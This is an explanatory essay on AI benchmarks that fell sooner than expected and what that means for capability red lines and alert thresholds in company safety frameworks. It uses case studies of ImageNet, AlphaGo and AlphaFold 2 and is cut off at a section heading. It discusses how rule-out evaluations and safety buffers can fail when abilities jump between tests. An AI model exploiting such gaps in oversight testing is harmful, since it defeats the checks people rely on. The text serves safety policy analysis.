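# When AI benchmarks thought unsolvable fall suddenly, and what that means for capability red lines

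## What makes a benchmark look unsolvable, and what a capability red line is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Since 2023, AI companies have also relied on tests to assess safety. Many of the companies that build the strongest models now publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for (such as help with a biological weapon or automated hacking) and what it will do if it finds them. A capability red line is a level of dangerous ability at which development or release must stop or change. The frameworks usually call it a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight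 give conditions for halting development.

A red line works only if a test gives warning before a model crosses it. A company trains a model, tests it, trains it further or builds a successor, and tests again, and nobody measures what happens in between. When Google DeepMind (2024), Google's AI laboratory, announced its own framework, it said the tests have to run often enough to give the company notice before a model reaches the threshold. How often that is depends on how fast abilities can grow. Several benchmarks fell within months after experts, the benchmarks' own designers or past trends had suggested they were far out of reach. If dangerous abilities can grow the same way, a model can pass a red line between one test and the next.

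### Threshold, response and safety buffer

A capability red line is a threshold paired with a promised response. In the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, one threshold is reached when a model could enable an amateur to carry out severe cyberattacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. As a model approaches that threshold, the company is to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and limit what users can get out of it. If those protections were not ready in time, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add other measures such as more precise tests.

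A company could draw the line on something other than ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses the alternatives in its *Issue Brief*. Training computation is easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less of it. Risk, meaning the probability of a given amount of harm, is closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for these models. Most frameworks use ability as a compromise. The Forum also explains that companies fix the line in advance because safeguards against severe harm can take a long time to build.

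Because tests come at intervals, a later model could reach the red line before the next full assessment. A company therefore needs a second, lower line, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls an alert threshold. When a model reaches it, the company examines the model more closely and prepares a response. The distance between the two lines is the safety buffer.

A buffer between the alert threshold and the red line works only if ability rises no faster than expected between tests. Suppose that ability rises 12 points a year on some scale and that a company tests every three months. A buffer of 3 points covers an ordinary quarter. But a single new model that brings six months of progress at once can go from just under the alert threshold to about 3 points past the red line, and no test would show this until after it had happened.

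Much of the reassurance in a framework comes from tests that models fail. Under Google DeepMind's 2026 rules, a model that has not reached a threshold counts as an acceptable risk, because it should lack the abilities that serious harm would require. A rule-out evaluation is a test used to show that a model lacks such an ability because it fails the test. That conclusion doesn't follow if the model could have passed with more help, and developers can no longer draw it once models start to pass.

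### What goes into a score

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines *saturation* as the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably tell the best models apart, and gives HumanEval, a set of programming problems, as an example. Top systems score too near the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this tends to happen within one to three years. A benchmark can also hide progress when it is too hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better.

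A *scaling trend* is a regular relation between the resources used to train a model and its performance. Ho and colleagues found that ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation across three generations of Meta's Llama models. On average, each tenfold increase in computation raised ability by about two thirds of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Raw computation doesn't account for better algorithms, so forecasters often use *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for them. If a new method needs a sixth of the computation to reach the same ability, a training run of unchanged size counts as six times as much effective compute. Six is also Ho and colleagues' central estimate for one year of algorithmic progress, though estimates from the models they used to calibrate it ranged from no gain to a factor of fifty. That uncertainty matters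 for red lines because Google DeepMind's 2024 framework defined its safety buffer partly as a factor of six in effective compute. Better algorithms alone would use up that buffer in a year at the central estimate, and in under six months at a factor of fifty.

*Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A model can use it to reason for longer or to make many attempts at the same problem. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and a Pro version that uses more computation on each answer. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Pro version is ahead of the standard one by about as much as the best models gain in two and a half months, although the error margins of the two overlap.

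*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, further training or extra computation. Part of it is the *harness*, the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. For example, if a model playing a long video game sees only the current screen, a harness that keeps notes on earlier rooms could let the same model finish the game instead of getting stuck on the first level. A published score therefore describes a model together with a harness and a computing budget, so a benchmark can fall without a new model. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework acknowledges the danger that outsiders may put much more work into elicitation than the company did in its own tests. Yet METR found a commitment to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve policies.

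### One scale for models and benchmarks

A single benchmark can't distinguish between systems that all score near the bottom or near the top, so tracking a long trend requires combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) attempts to do this. It draws on item response theory, a branch of statistics that educators use to compare students who sat different exams. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied the theory to AI systems and put ability and difficulty on the same scale, so that a system of ability 4 has an even chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 4.

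Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula. For a model with capability *C* and a benchmark with difficulty *D*,

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A stronger model should score above that and a weaker one below. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise around 50%.

The statistical model uses the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores at once. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, then A and C can be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The version that Ho and colleagues published in 2025 used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

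The slope explains a good deal about why benchmarks seem to collapse. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI. The best ECI score has risen in a fairly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's figures from September 2026. At that pace, the climb from 20% to 80% takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

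The formula also shows how a benchmark can look hopeless shortly before scores climb. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a model 22 points below the difficulty level should score about 1%, yet at 14 points a year it is only a year and a half from the halfway mark. The difficulty estimate is also worst at this stage. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where there is little to fit.

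The index is a single number and cannot describe everything a model does, which matters for safety. Claude models, for example, scored higher on a programming benchmark than their overall level predicted, and lower on one that involves images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that developers can train towards particular benchmarks, which inflates the estimate, and that a specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field. A modest ECI is therefore no evidence that a model cannot hack.

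### Three grounds for calling a task out of reach

People who call a benchmark unsolvable for now may have quite different reasons, and the reasons fail in different ways.

One ground for judging a benchmark unsolvable is extrapolation, which extends the trend in past scores to estimate when they will reach the top. This at least produces a date and a margin of error, but it assumes that whatever caused past progress will continue. Ho and colleagues tested that assumption by extending the trend from the start of September 2024 as if they didn't know what came later. Their projection was somewhat too low for the following year, most likely because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They deliberately chose the hardest date for the method, right before the first such models came out, but a forecaster at the time could not have known that it was a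 bad date to forecast from.

Expert forecasts that a problem will take many years to solve are harder to analyze. Before AlphaGo beat a professional Go player in 2015, experts commonly thought that was about ten years away. Such a forecast combines a sense of the trend, a sense of how hard the problem is, and a guess about when someone will have the missing idea. Experts seldom state these separately, so it is hard to know what evidence should change their minds.

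A benchmark can also look unsolvable because of an argument that current methods cannot do the task in principle, however much anyone scales them up. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a similar case in physics. Superconductors conduct electricity with no resistance, but only when they are very cold. In 1957 physicists developed a theory explaining this, which they took to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a material that superconducted at around that temperature, which nobody had expected of a ceramic. The next year, a related material superconducted above 90 kelvin.

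An argument of this kind gives no date, though people tend to infer one. The claim "Networks trained in this way will never solve these puzzles" may be entirely correct, but it offers no protection, because people could start training networks differently at any time. If the method is the obstacle, the right method could remove it all at once, so the argument is a reason to expect a jump at some unknown time rather than a long wait.

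### Measuring a jump

To tell a jump from ordinary fast progress, one needs a unit. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from a research group that studied the history of technology for clues about AI, uses years of progress at the old rate:

$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{old rate per year}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classed discontinuities of at least 10 years as substantial and those of at least 100 years as large, and it found some of both. It called a discontinuity "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point plainly departed from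 it.

The same calculation can measure a discontinuity in months. The best ECI score before reasoning models was 130, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. In September, OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so o1-mini made about thirteen months of progress in under three, a discontinuity of a little over ten months. The uncertainty in o1-mini's score alone means the discontinuity could be anywhere from three to thirteen months. The earlier rate of progress is also debatable. AI Impacts usually calculates it as the average rate between the first and last earlier points. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that rate is only 3 points a year, which makes the discontinuity about two years.

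ImageNet shows how much smaller a famous breakthrough can look under this measure. From 2010, researchers competed every year to write programs that sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using about 1.2 million images for training. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and the "top-5 error" is the share of photographs for which none of the five was right. The figures to 2014 come from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), and the later ones from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

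| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

No entry had an error below 25% before AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Anyone who looked only at the other entries that year would have concluded that progress had stalled.

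Earlier winners had described each image using features that people had designed, then trained a fairly simple classifier on those descriptions. AlexNet, a deep neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers, instead learned its own features from the raw colour values. The organisers called 2012 a turning point, and in 2013 the vast majority of entrants used networks of the same kind.

Yet AlexNet's discontinuity was far smaller than ten years. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 in 2012. That is just under four years of progress at the earlier rate in one year, so the discontinuity is about three years. Raw percentages are a poor scale for this, since cutting an error from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeats the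 calculation with the logarithm of the error, which gives four years, and with the reciprocal of the error, which gives six. All three estimates rest on a trend of only two points, so nobody could have said with much confidence what error to expect in 2012.

The faster improvement that followed probably mattered more than the initial jump. At the 2010–2011 rate of progress, the winning error would not have reached 5%, roughly what a trained human achieves, until nearly 2020. ResNet got below 5% in 2015. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the winning error was under 2.5% and there was little left to measure.

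### Sudden, surprising, discontinuous

Writers on AI progress often use "sudden", "surprising" and "discontinuous" as if they meant the same thing. Progress is sudden if little time passed between failure and success, and surprising if somebody didn't expect it. It is discontinuous if it departs from a measured trend, so the term is meaningful only when the trend is specified.

A benchmark can fall suddenly without a jump in underlying capability, as the steep curve of ARC-AGI shows. That alone can make a carelessly chosen safety buffer inadequate. Suppose a company sets its alert threshold at a score of 60% and its red line at 80%. If capability grows by 14 ECI points a year, models take more than ten months to cross that 20-percentage-point gap on a benchmark with a curve as shallow as WeirdML's, but four months on one as steep as ARC-AGI's.

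The advances that surprise experts most are also not always the ones that jump furthest ahead of the trend. The ceramic of 1986 astonished physicists, but the temperature at which it superconducted was not far above the existing trend. The big jump in temperature came a year later, when the theoretical shock was already over. In 1957, intercontinental missiles cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes, centuries ahead of the old trend in speed across the Atlantic, yet Grace argues that an attentive observer could have predicted it. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, and an unpowered missile has to fly extremely fast to cover that distance, so the record was bound to jump as soon as rockets had the range. A dangerous ability that needs several skills at once might arrive in the same way, with no sign of it in tests of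 the whole task until the last skill is in place. Any warning would be in the trends for the separate skills.

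## Go: a game experts put ten years away, won in 2015

In October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-size board without a handicap. About a year and a half earlier, *Wired* magazine had asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions.

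The win clearly surprised people. It is harder to say whether it was also a jump ahead of the trend, and the answer depends on which version of AlphaGo you measure.

### Why chess methods failed

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to control more of the board and can capture the other's stones by surrounding them. A chess program tries each legal move, each reply and so on to some depth, then scores the positions it reaches. A chess player has about 35 moves to choose from and a Go player about 250, according to Big Think. Looking four moves ahead therefore means checking about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

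Scoring a position was a worse problem. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but in Go all stones are alike, and a large group may be worth a lot or nothing depending on an unfinished fight. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) noted that many researchers had concluded that no program could represent or learn a good scoring function for Go.

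Faster computers also did little to strengthen Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Chess programs could use the extra processing power to look further ahead, but Go programs had no good way to use it.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The first change of method came in 2006. *Monte Carlo tree search* avoids scoring unfinished positions by playing games to the end, where it is easy to tell who won. The program keeps a tree of the positions it has examined, and repeats these steps thousands of times before each move:

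1. It starts from the current position and follows the tree, choosing moves that have done well so far or that it has hardly tried.
2. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. It plays fast, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends. This is called a *rollout*.
4. It records the result at every position it passed through.

It then plays the move it has tried most often. The usual rule for step 1, called UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

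$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move, *w* is how many of those tries it won, *N* is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and *c* sets how much it explores. Suppose that *c* is 1, and that one move has won 60 of 100 tries and another 4 of 10. The first gets 0.82 and the second 1.09, so the program tries the second next, because ten games are too few to dismiss it.

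The average result of thousands of random games is a much better guide to a position than the result of one. Hardware therefore mattered again after 2006, because a faster computer could play more games and many processors could share the work.

### How far away the professionals were

Go players measure a gap in strength in handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. One amateur rank, or *dan*, is worth about one stone. In March 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a former Japanese champion, after receiving four handicap stones. A year later it beat another professional, Norimoto Yoda, with the same handicap, as The Escapist reported in *Computer Beats Grandmaster Yoda at Go*.

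By computer-go.info's conversion, a top professional is equivalent to an amateur 9-dan, and a four-stone handicap is worth three and a half stones. That puts Crazy Stone at about amateur 5.5-dan, three and a half stones below a top professional. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. At that rate, a program would have caught up in late 2016, or in late 2017 counting from the second match. Two wins are thin evidence, and this calculation is easy to make in hindsight, but both dates are well before 2024.

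Some forecasts were close. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake human players in four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, gave it five years at most. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, made much the same ten-year estimate as Coulom, but he made it in 2007, when it was about right. *The New York Times* had suggested in 1997 that Go might take a hundred years or more, a line that Wei repeats in *Notch one more for computers*.

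Some experts thought Go was ten years away, but not all did. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey, and before AlphaGo's win he had publicly called Coulom's guess too pessimistic. Coulom had reason to be pessimistic, because the best programs' ranks on the main Go server had been rising more slowly. But his guess didn't cover what would happen if someone changed the method or put much more effort into the problem.

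### What an observer could have seen in 2014

In July 2014, *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) still presented randomness as the way programs might finally master the game. By December there was good evidence for a different approach, because two groups had independently trained neural networks to predict expert players' moves. The networks were of the same general kind that had won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

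In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained an eight-layer network that predicted 44% of expert moves. Earlier programs had managed 35% to 39%. Maddison and colleagues, most of them at Google, reached 55% with 12 layers and about 29 million positions from games on a Go server. Both teams also had their networks play against GnuGo, an older program that used traditional search. The networks did no search and played the move they rated most likely.

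| Network | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

A *filter* is a pattern detector that the network learns, so more filters and layers mean a larger network. Larger networks kept getting better, and Maddison and colleagues saw signs that further improvement was possible. Play also improved much faster than prediction. A gain of about ten percentage points in accuracy took the smallest network from losing nearly every game to winning most of them.

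The largest network won about half its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program that simulated about two million positions per move. When Pachi got ten times as many rollouts, the network won only 11% of games. The network could also guide a search, because the expert's move was among its top ten choices 94% of the time. A program could therefore ignore most of the 250 legal moves and seldom miss a good one. Maddison and colleagues tried a simple combination of network and search, which beat the network alone in 87% of games.

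Anyone who read the paper in December 2014 had good reason to shorten a ten-year forecast. Aja Huang and David Silver, who co-wrote it, went on to lead the work on AlphaGo. The paper did not, however, include a network that could estimate which player was winning.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo added a *value network*, which estimates from a position who will win. Many researchers had thought such a scoring function impossible. To build it, DeepMind first trained a *policy network* to predict expert moves, much as in the 2014 work. It then had the policy network play against itself and adjusted it towards moves that won. Finally, DeepMind trained the value network on games played by this stronger version.

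During a game, AlphaGo still ran a Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network steered the search towards a few promising moves, and the program scored each new position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast rollout. It therefore needed to examine far fewer positions. The version that played in 2016 examined about 100,000 moves per second, compared with 100 million for Deep Blue, according to Okun's report from the 2017 Future of Go summit.

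Silver, Huang and colleagues described the system in *Nature* in January 2016 and tested it with parts removed, which is called an *ablation*. AlphaGo was strongest with both ways of scoring positions but was still competitive with either alone. The policy network that only imitated experts steered the search better than the stronger one that had learned from self-play. The researchers guessed that the imitating network suggested a wider range of moves. Self-play therefore helped AlphaGo only through the value network.

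Fan Hui lost all five formal games to AlphaGo in October 2015 but won two of five informal games with less time per move. Silver and Hassabis (2016) did not announce the match until 27 January 2016, in *AlphaGo*, so the public record of Go programs was out of date for three months. In March, AlphaGo won 4–1 in Seoul against Lee Sedol, whom Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*, calls the world's best player.

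### How much came from hardware

AlphaGo used far more computing power than earlier Go programs. Against Fan Hui, it ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), which are good at running neural networks. Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, and Crazy Stone used no GPUs. Greater spending on hardware may therefore seem to explain the win.

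The comparison of one machine with many suggests otherwise. On a single machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo lost only one of about 500 games against other programs, including Crazy Stone. The version on many machines beat the single-machine version 77% of the time. Players' strength is often given in Elo points, and the gap that corresponds to a winning rate *p* is

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

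A 77% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 210 Elo points. Christiano puts the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year, so using 22 times as many GPUs added roughly as much strength as one year of ordinary progress. The extra GPUs may still have decided the match, since Brundage thinks Fan Hui could well have won games against the single-machine version.

Brundage attributes more of AlphaGo's strength to hardware, because the program was much weaker with less of it. Its rating was about 2,200 with one GPU, only slightly above Crazy Stone's, and well over 3,000 in the largest version, a gain of more than 800 points with no change of method. If spreading the program over many machines accounts for a little over 200 of those points, most of the rest came from giving a single machine a few more GPUs.

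But those GPUs ran AlphaGo's neural networks, and Crazy Stone had none. As in 2006, a new method made it possible to turn hardware into playing strength, so the contributions of method and hardware don't simply add together. It would help to know how Crazy Stone would have done on a cluster the size of AlphaGo's, an experiment Brundage suggests but had no result for.

Another team's progress also suggests that the gains came from the method. Before the AlphaGo announcement, one or two researchers at Facebook had built a Go program around neural networks, and it improved by two to three dan in a few months. By Okun's account, the version of AlphaGo that played Ke Jie in May 2017 ran on one machine and used a tenth of the computation of the version that had beaten Lee.

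Extra computation during play still made programs stronger. Shortly before the Lee match, Brundage extrapolated the relation between GPUs and Elo to AlphaGo's longer thinking time in the match and got a rating close to Lee's. DeepMind had also improved the program by then, so the match was not a clean test of the projection. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of a later DeepMind system, found that doubling the search still added about 200 Elo points, equal to a year of progress at the old rate.

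### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that AI could become dangerous very suddenly. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he pointed out that AlphaGo contained little new technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". In hindsight, nearly every part of it had a precursor, but those precursors had not produced programs that played almost as well. Yudkowsky expects more dangerous systems to follow the same pattern.

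Christiano replied that AlphaGo was more or less on schedule for progress of one stone a year. The best programs of 2012 played at about amateur 4- to 5-dan. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four to five stones stronger, and one of those stones came from extra computation during play. The best humans were only another stone or two ahead.

Yudkowsky distrusted Christiano's use of "stones" to measure progress, because someone who wants the past to look smooth can search for a measure that makes it so. Going from a 5-dan amateur to a top professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. Christiano answered that his stones were fixed amounts of Elo and that the graph he was using dated from before AlphaGo. That answers the charge of hindsight fairly well, but it doesn't settle how strong the 2012 programs were, which Yudkowsky also questioned.

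Christiano conceded a larger jump for the later versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero, which he calls AlphaZero, learned from self-play with no human games. By DeepMind's ratings, it was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 11 years. Christiano subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more because self-play ratings tend to exaggerate gaps at the top. His estimate rose from five or six years at the start of the conversation to "probably 10" at the end.

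AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it amounts to at least ten years of progress, but it has not said whether Go qualifies. The 21 case studies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) include chess and image recognition but not Go. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also from AI Impacts, mentions the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity and says that the group has not investigated it.

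On these figures, the old trend predicted fairly well when programs would reach the best humans, but not how fast they would improve afterwards. In two years, DeepMind went from the AlphaGo of October 2015 to AlphaGo Zero, which was about eight stones stronger. For someone testing once a year, a buffer of two stones, which allows for twice the usual progress, would have been too small.

Christiano attributes the jump to how little anyone had invested in Go. A team of 15 to 20 people with Google's computers could therefore make a lot of progress quickly, and he expects fewer such jumps in technologies that already attract heavy investment. Chess fits this explanation: people worked on it steadily for decades, and AI Impacts found no jump in the best program's rating equal to more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. If Christiano is right, trends are least reliable for abilities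 that nobody has yet tried hard to produce, because slow progress may mostly reflect the lack of effort. Some of the abilities listed in safety frameworks could be of that kind.

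## Protein structure prediction: a new network design and modest computing power

In November 2020, the organisers of a long-running contest to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence announced that DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 had largely solved the problem. Christiano explains the jump in Go by a lack of earlier investment. That explanation fits proteins less well, because biologists had worked on the problem for half a century and 97 research groups took part in the 2020 contest.

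### A fifty-year-old problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the amino acid sequence cheaply from the gene, but measuring the shape in a laboratory takes months or years. *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of the result, reports about 180 million known sequences but only about 170,000 measured structures.

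In 1961 Christian Anfinsen showed by experiment that a protein's sequence encodes its folded shape, as Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) recount in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. In principle, a computer could work out the shape from the sequence. But it cannot try every shape. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could fold in 10<sup>300</sup> ways, too many to check in the age of the universe. Simulating the physics of folding is also very slow, and by 2021 it had worked only for proteins of up to about 80 amino acids.

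Researchers can use evolution as a shortcut to predicting a protein's shape. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes but somewhat different sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit a change at the other. To find such pairs, researchers line up many related sequences in a table called a *multiple sequence alignment*.

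### How CASP scores a prediction

In the early 1990s, some research groups reported successful predictions of structures they may already have known. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994 to provide a fair test. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose structures are not yet public. Entrants receive the sequences and usually have three weeks to submit predictions. The assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging. The proteins are new each time, so nobody can train a program on the answers, but some rounds are harder than others.

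The main score is the *global distance test*, or GDT. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the 2020 contest, explain it in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. A computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks how far each amino acid is from its correct position. Then

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_1$ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (Å) of the right place, $P_2$ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and a prediction places 30 of them within 1 Å, 50 within 2 Å, 80 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å. Its score is (30 + 50 + 80 + 100) / 4 = 65.

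A score of about 20 is no better than chance. At 50 the overall fold is right, and above 80 more and more of the details are right too. A score of 100 is practically out of reach because laboratory measurements also contain errors. Moult considers about 90 competitive with experiment, while Lupas and colleagues put full experimental accuracy at 95.

### The scores from 2002 to 2020

Overall progress largely stalled between the 2002 and 2016 contests, and some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. Scores then rose sharply twice. The table separately lists the hard targets, which are proteins with no detectable relative of known structure.

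| Contest | Best group | Median GDT, hard targets | Median GDT, all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | Academic group | about 40 | – |
| CASP13 (2018) | AlphaFold 1 | 58.9 | 68.5 |
| CASP14 (2020) | AlphaFold 2 | 87.0 | 92.4 |

Several groups improved in 2018 because they had started using deep neural networks. AlphaFold 1 had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 was far ahead. The organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that another group outscored AlphaFold 2 on only four of the 96 targets. The best prediction scored above 90 on about two thirds of the 96.

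The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's team could check using a protein whose structure they had failed for almost ten years to work out from their own laboratory data, so nobody could have leaked the answer. They added it to the contest, and AlphaFold 2's prediction was accurate enough to let them solve the structure. The next-best predictions scored around 55 and were poor starting points.

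Whether this was a discontinuity depends heavily on where the earlier trend starts. From 2016 to 2018, the best median score on hard targets rose by about 9.5 points a year. It rose another 28 points by 2020, which would have taken about three years at that rate, so progress was only about one year ahead of the trend. Measured against the flat period before 2016, the discontinuity would be enormous, but that figure would mean very little because it comes from dividing by a rate close to zero.

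Forecasters were off by more than a year. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had built his own prediction program, extended the recent trend in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) and expected a median score between 70 and 90 in 2022. He admitted in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he hadn't expected most targets to pass 90 until the late 2020s. By his account, the second-best group in 2020 performed about as well as his forecast implied, so his mistake was failing to anticipate one laboratory's progress.

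Some researchers also argued that the dominant approach could not reach atomic accuracy. In 2008 the CASP organisers added a category for refining predictions because they believed that data-based methods would hit a limit and that going further would require simulating physical forces. AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy without such a simulation. It finished with a short physical clean-up, but Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that this step only removed impossible bond shapes and did not improve the score.

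### From AlphaFold 1 to AlphaFold 2

The two programs share a name and little else. AlphaFold 1 worked in separate stages:

1. It reduced the multiple sequence alignment to statistics on how strongly each pair of positions varied together.
2. A neural network of the kind used for images turned these statistics into a table of likely distances between amino acids.
3. A separate optimisation procedure bent the chain until it matched those distances as closely as possible.

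The predicted distances could contradict one another. If the network predicted that amino acid A was 5 Å from B, B was 5 Å from C, and A was 15 Å from C, no arrangement in space would fit. The optimisation had to find a compromise. Because it was not part of the network, training could not correct the network for errors in the final shape.

AlphaFold 2 is a single network that takes in the aligned sequences themselves and produces the positions of the atoms. DeepMind trained the whole network together to reduce the error in the final structure, an approach called *end-to-end* training. The first part, the Evoformer, works on two tables, one with a row for each related sequence and the other with an entry for each pair of amino acids. Each of its 48 successive blocks updates each table using the other.

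The updates rely on *attention*, a technique from language processing in which a network learns which parts of its input should influence which others. Attention can directly link two amino acids that are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein, whereas image networks mostly combine neighbouring entries. The Evoformer also updates pairs in triangles, so that its information about the pairs AB and BC affects its estimate for AC. This makes contradictions like the one above less likely.

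The second part of the network builds the shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece with its own position and orientation, and moves all the pieces at once. The chain may break temporarily, which lets the network correct one region without disturbing the others. AlphaFold 2 then feeds the result back through the whole network up to three more times, a procedure called *recycling*.

Relatively few measured structures were available for training, so DeepMind also used predictions from an earlier version of the network. That version predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the researchers kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from these predictions and a quarter from measured structures. They hid parts of the input so that the new network could not easily reproduce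 the old one's predictions.

Much of this had precursors. Attention-based networks for language dated from 2017, and AlQuraishi and John Ingraham and colleagues had already built end-to-end programs for proteins. But those programs were less accurate than the conventional ones, so they gave little reason to expect a jump. The Go networks of 2014 gave a clearer warning because they already played well.

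### Which parts mattered

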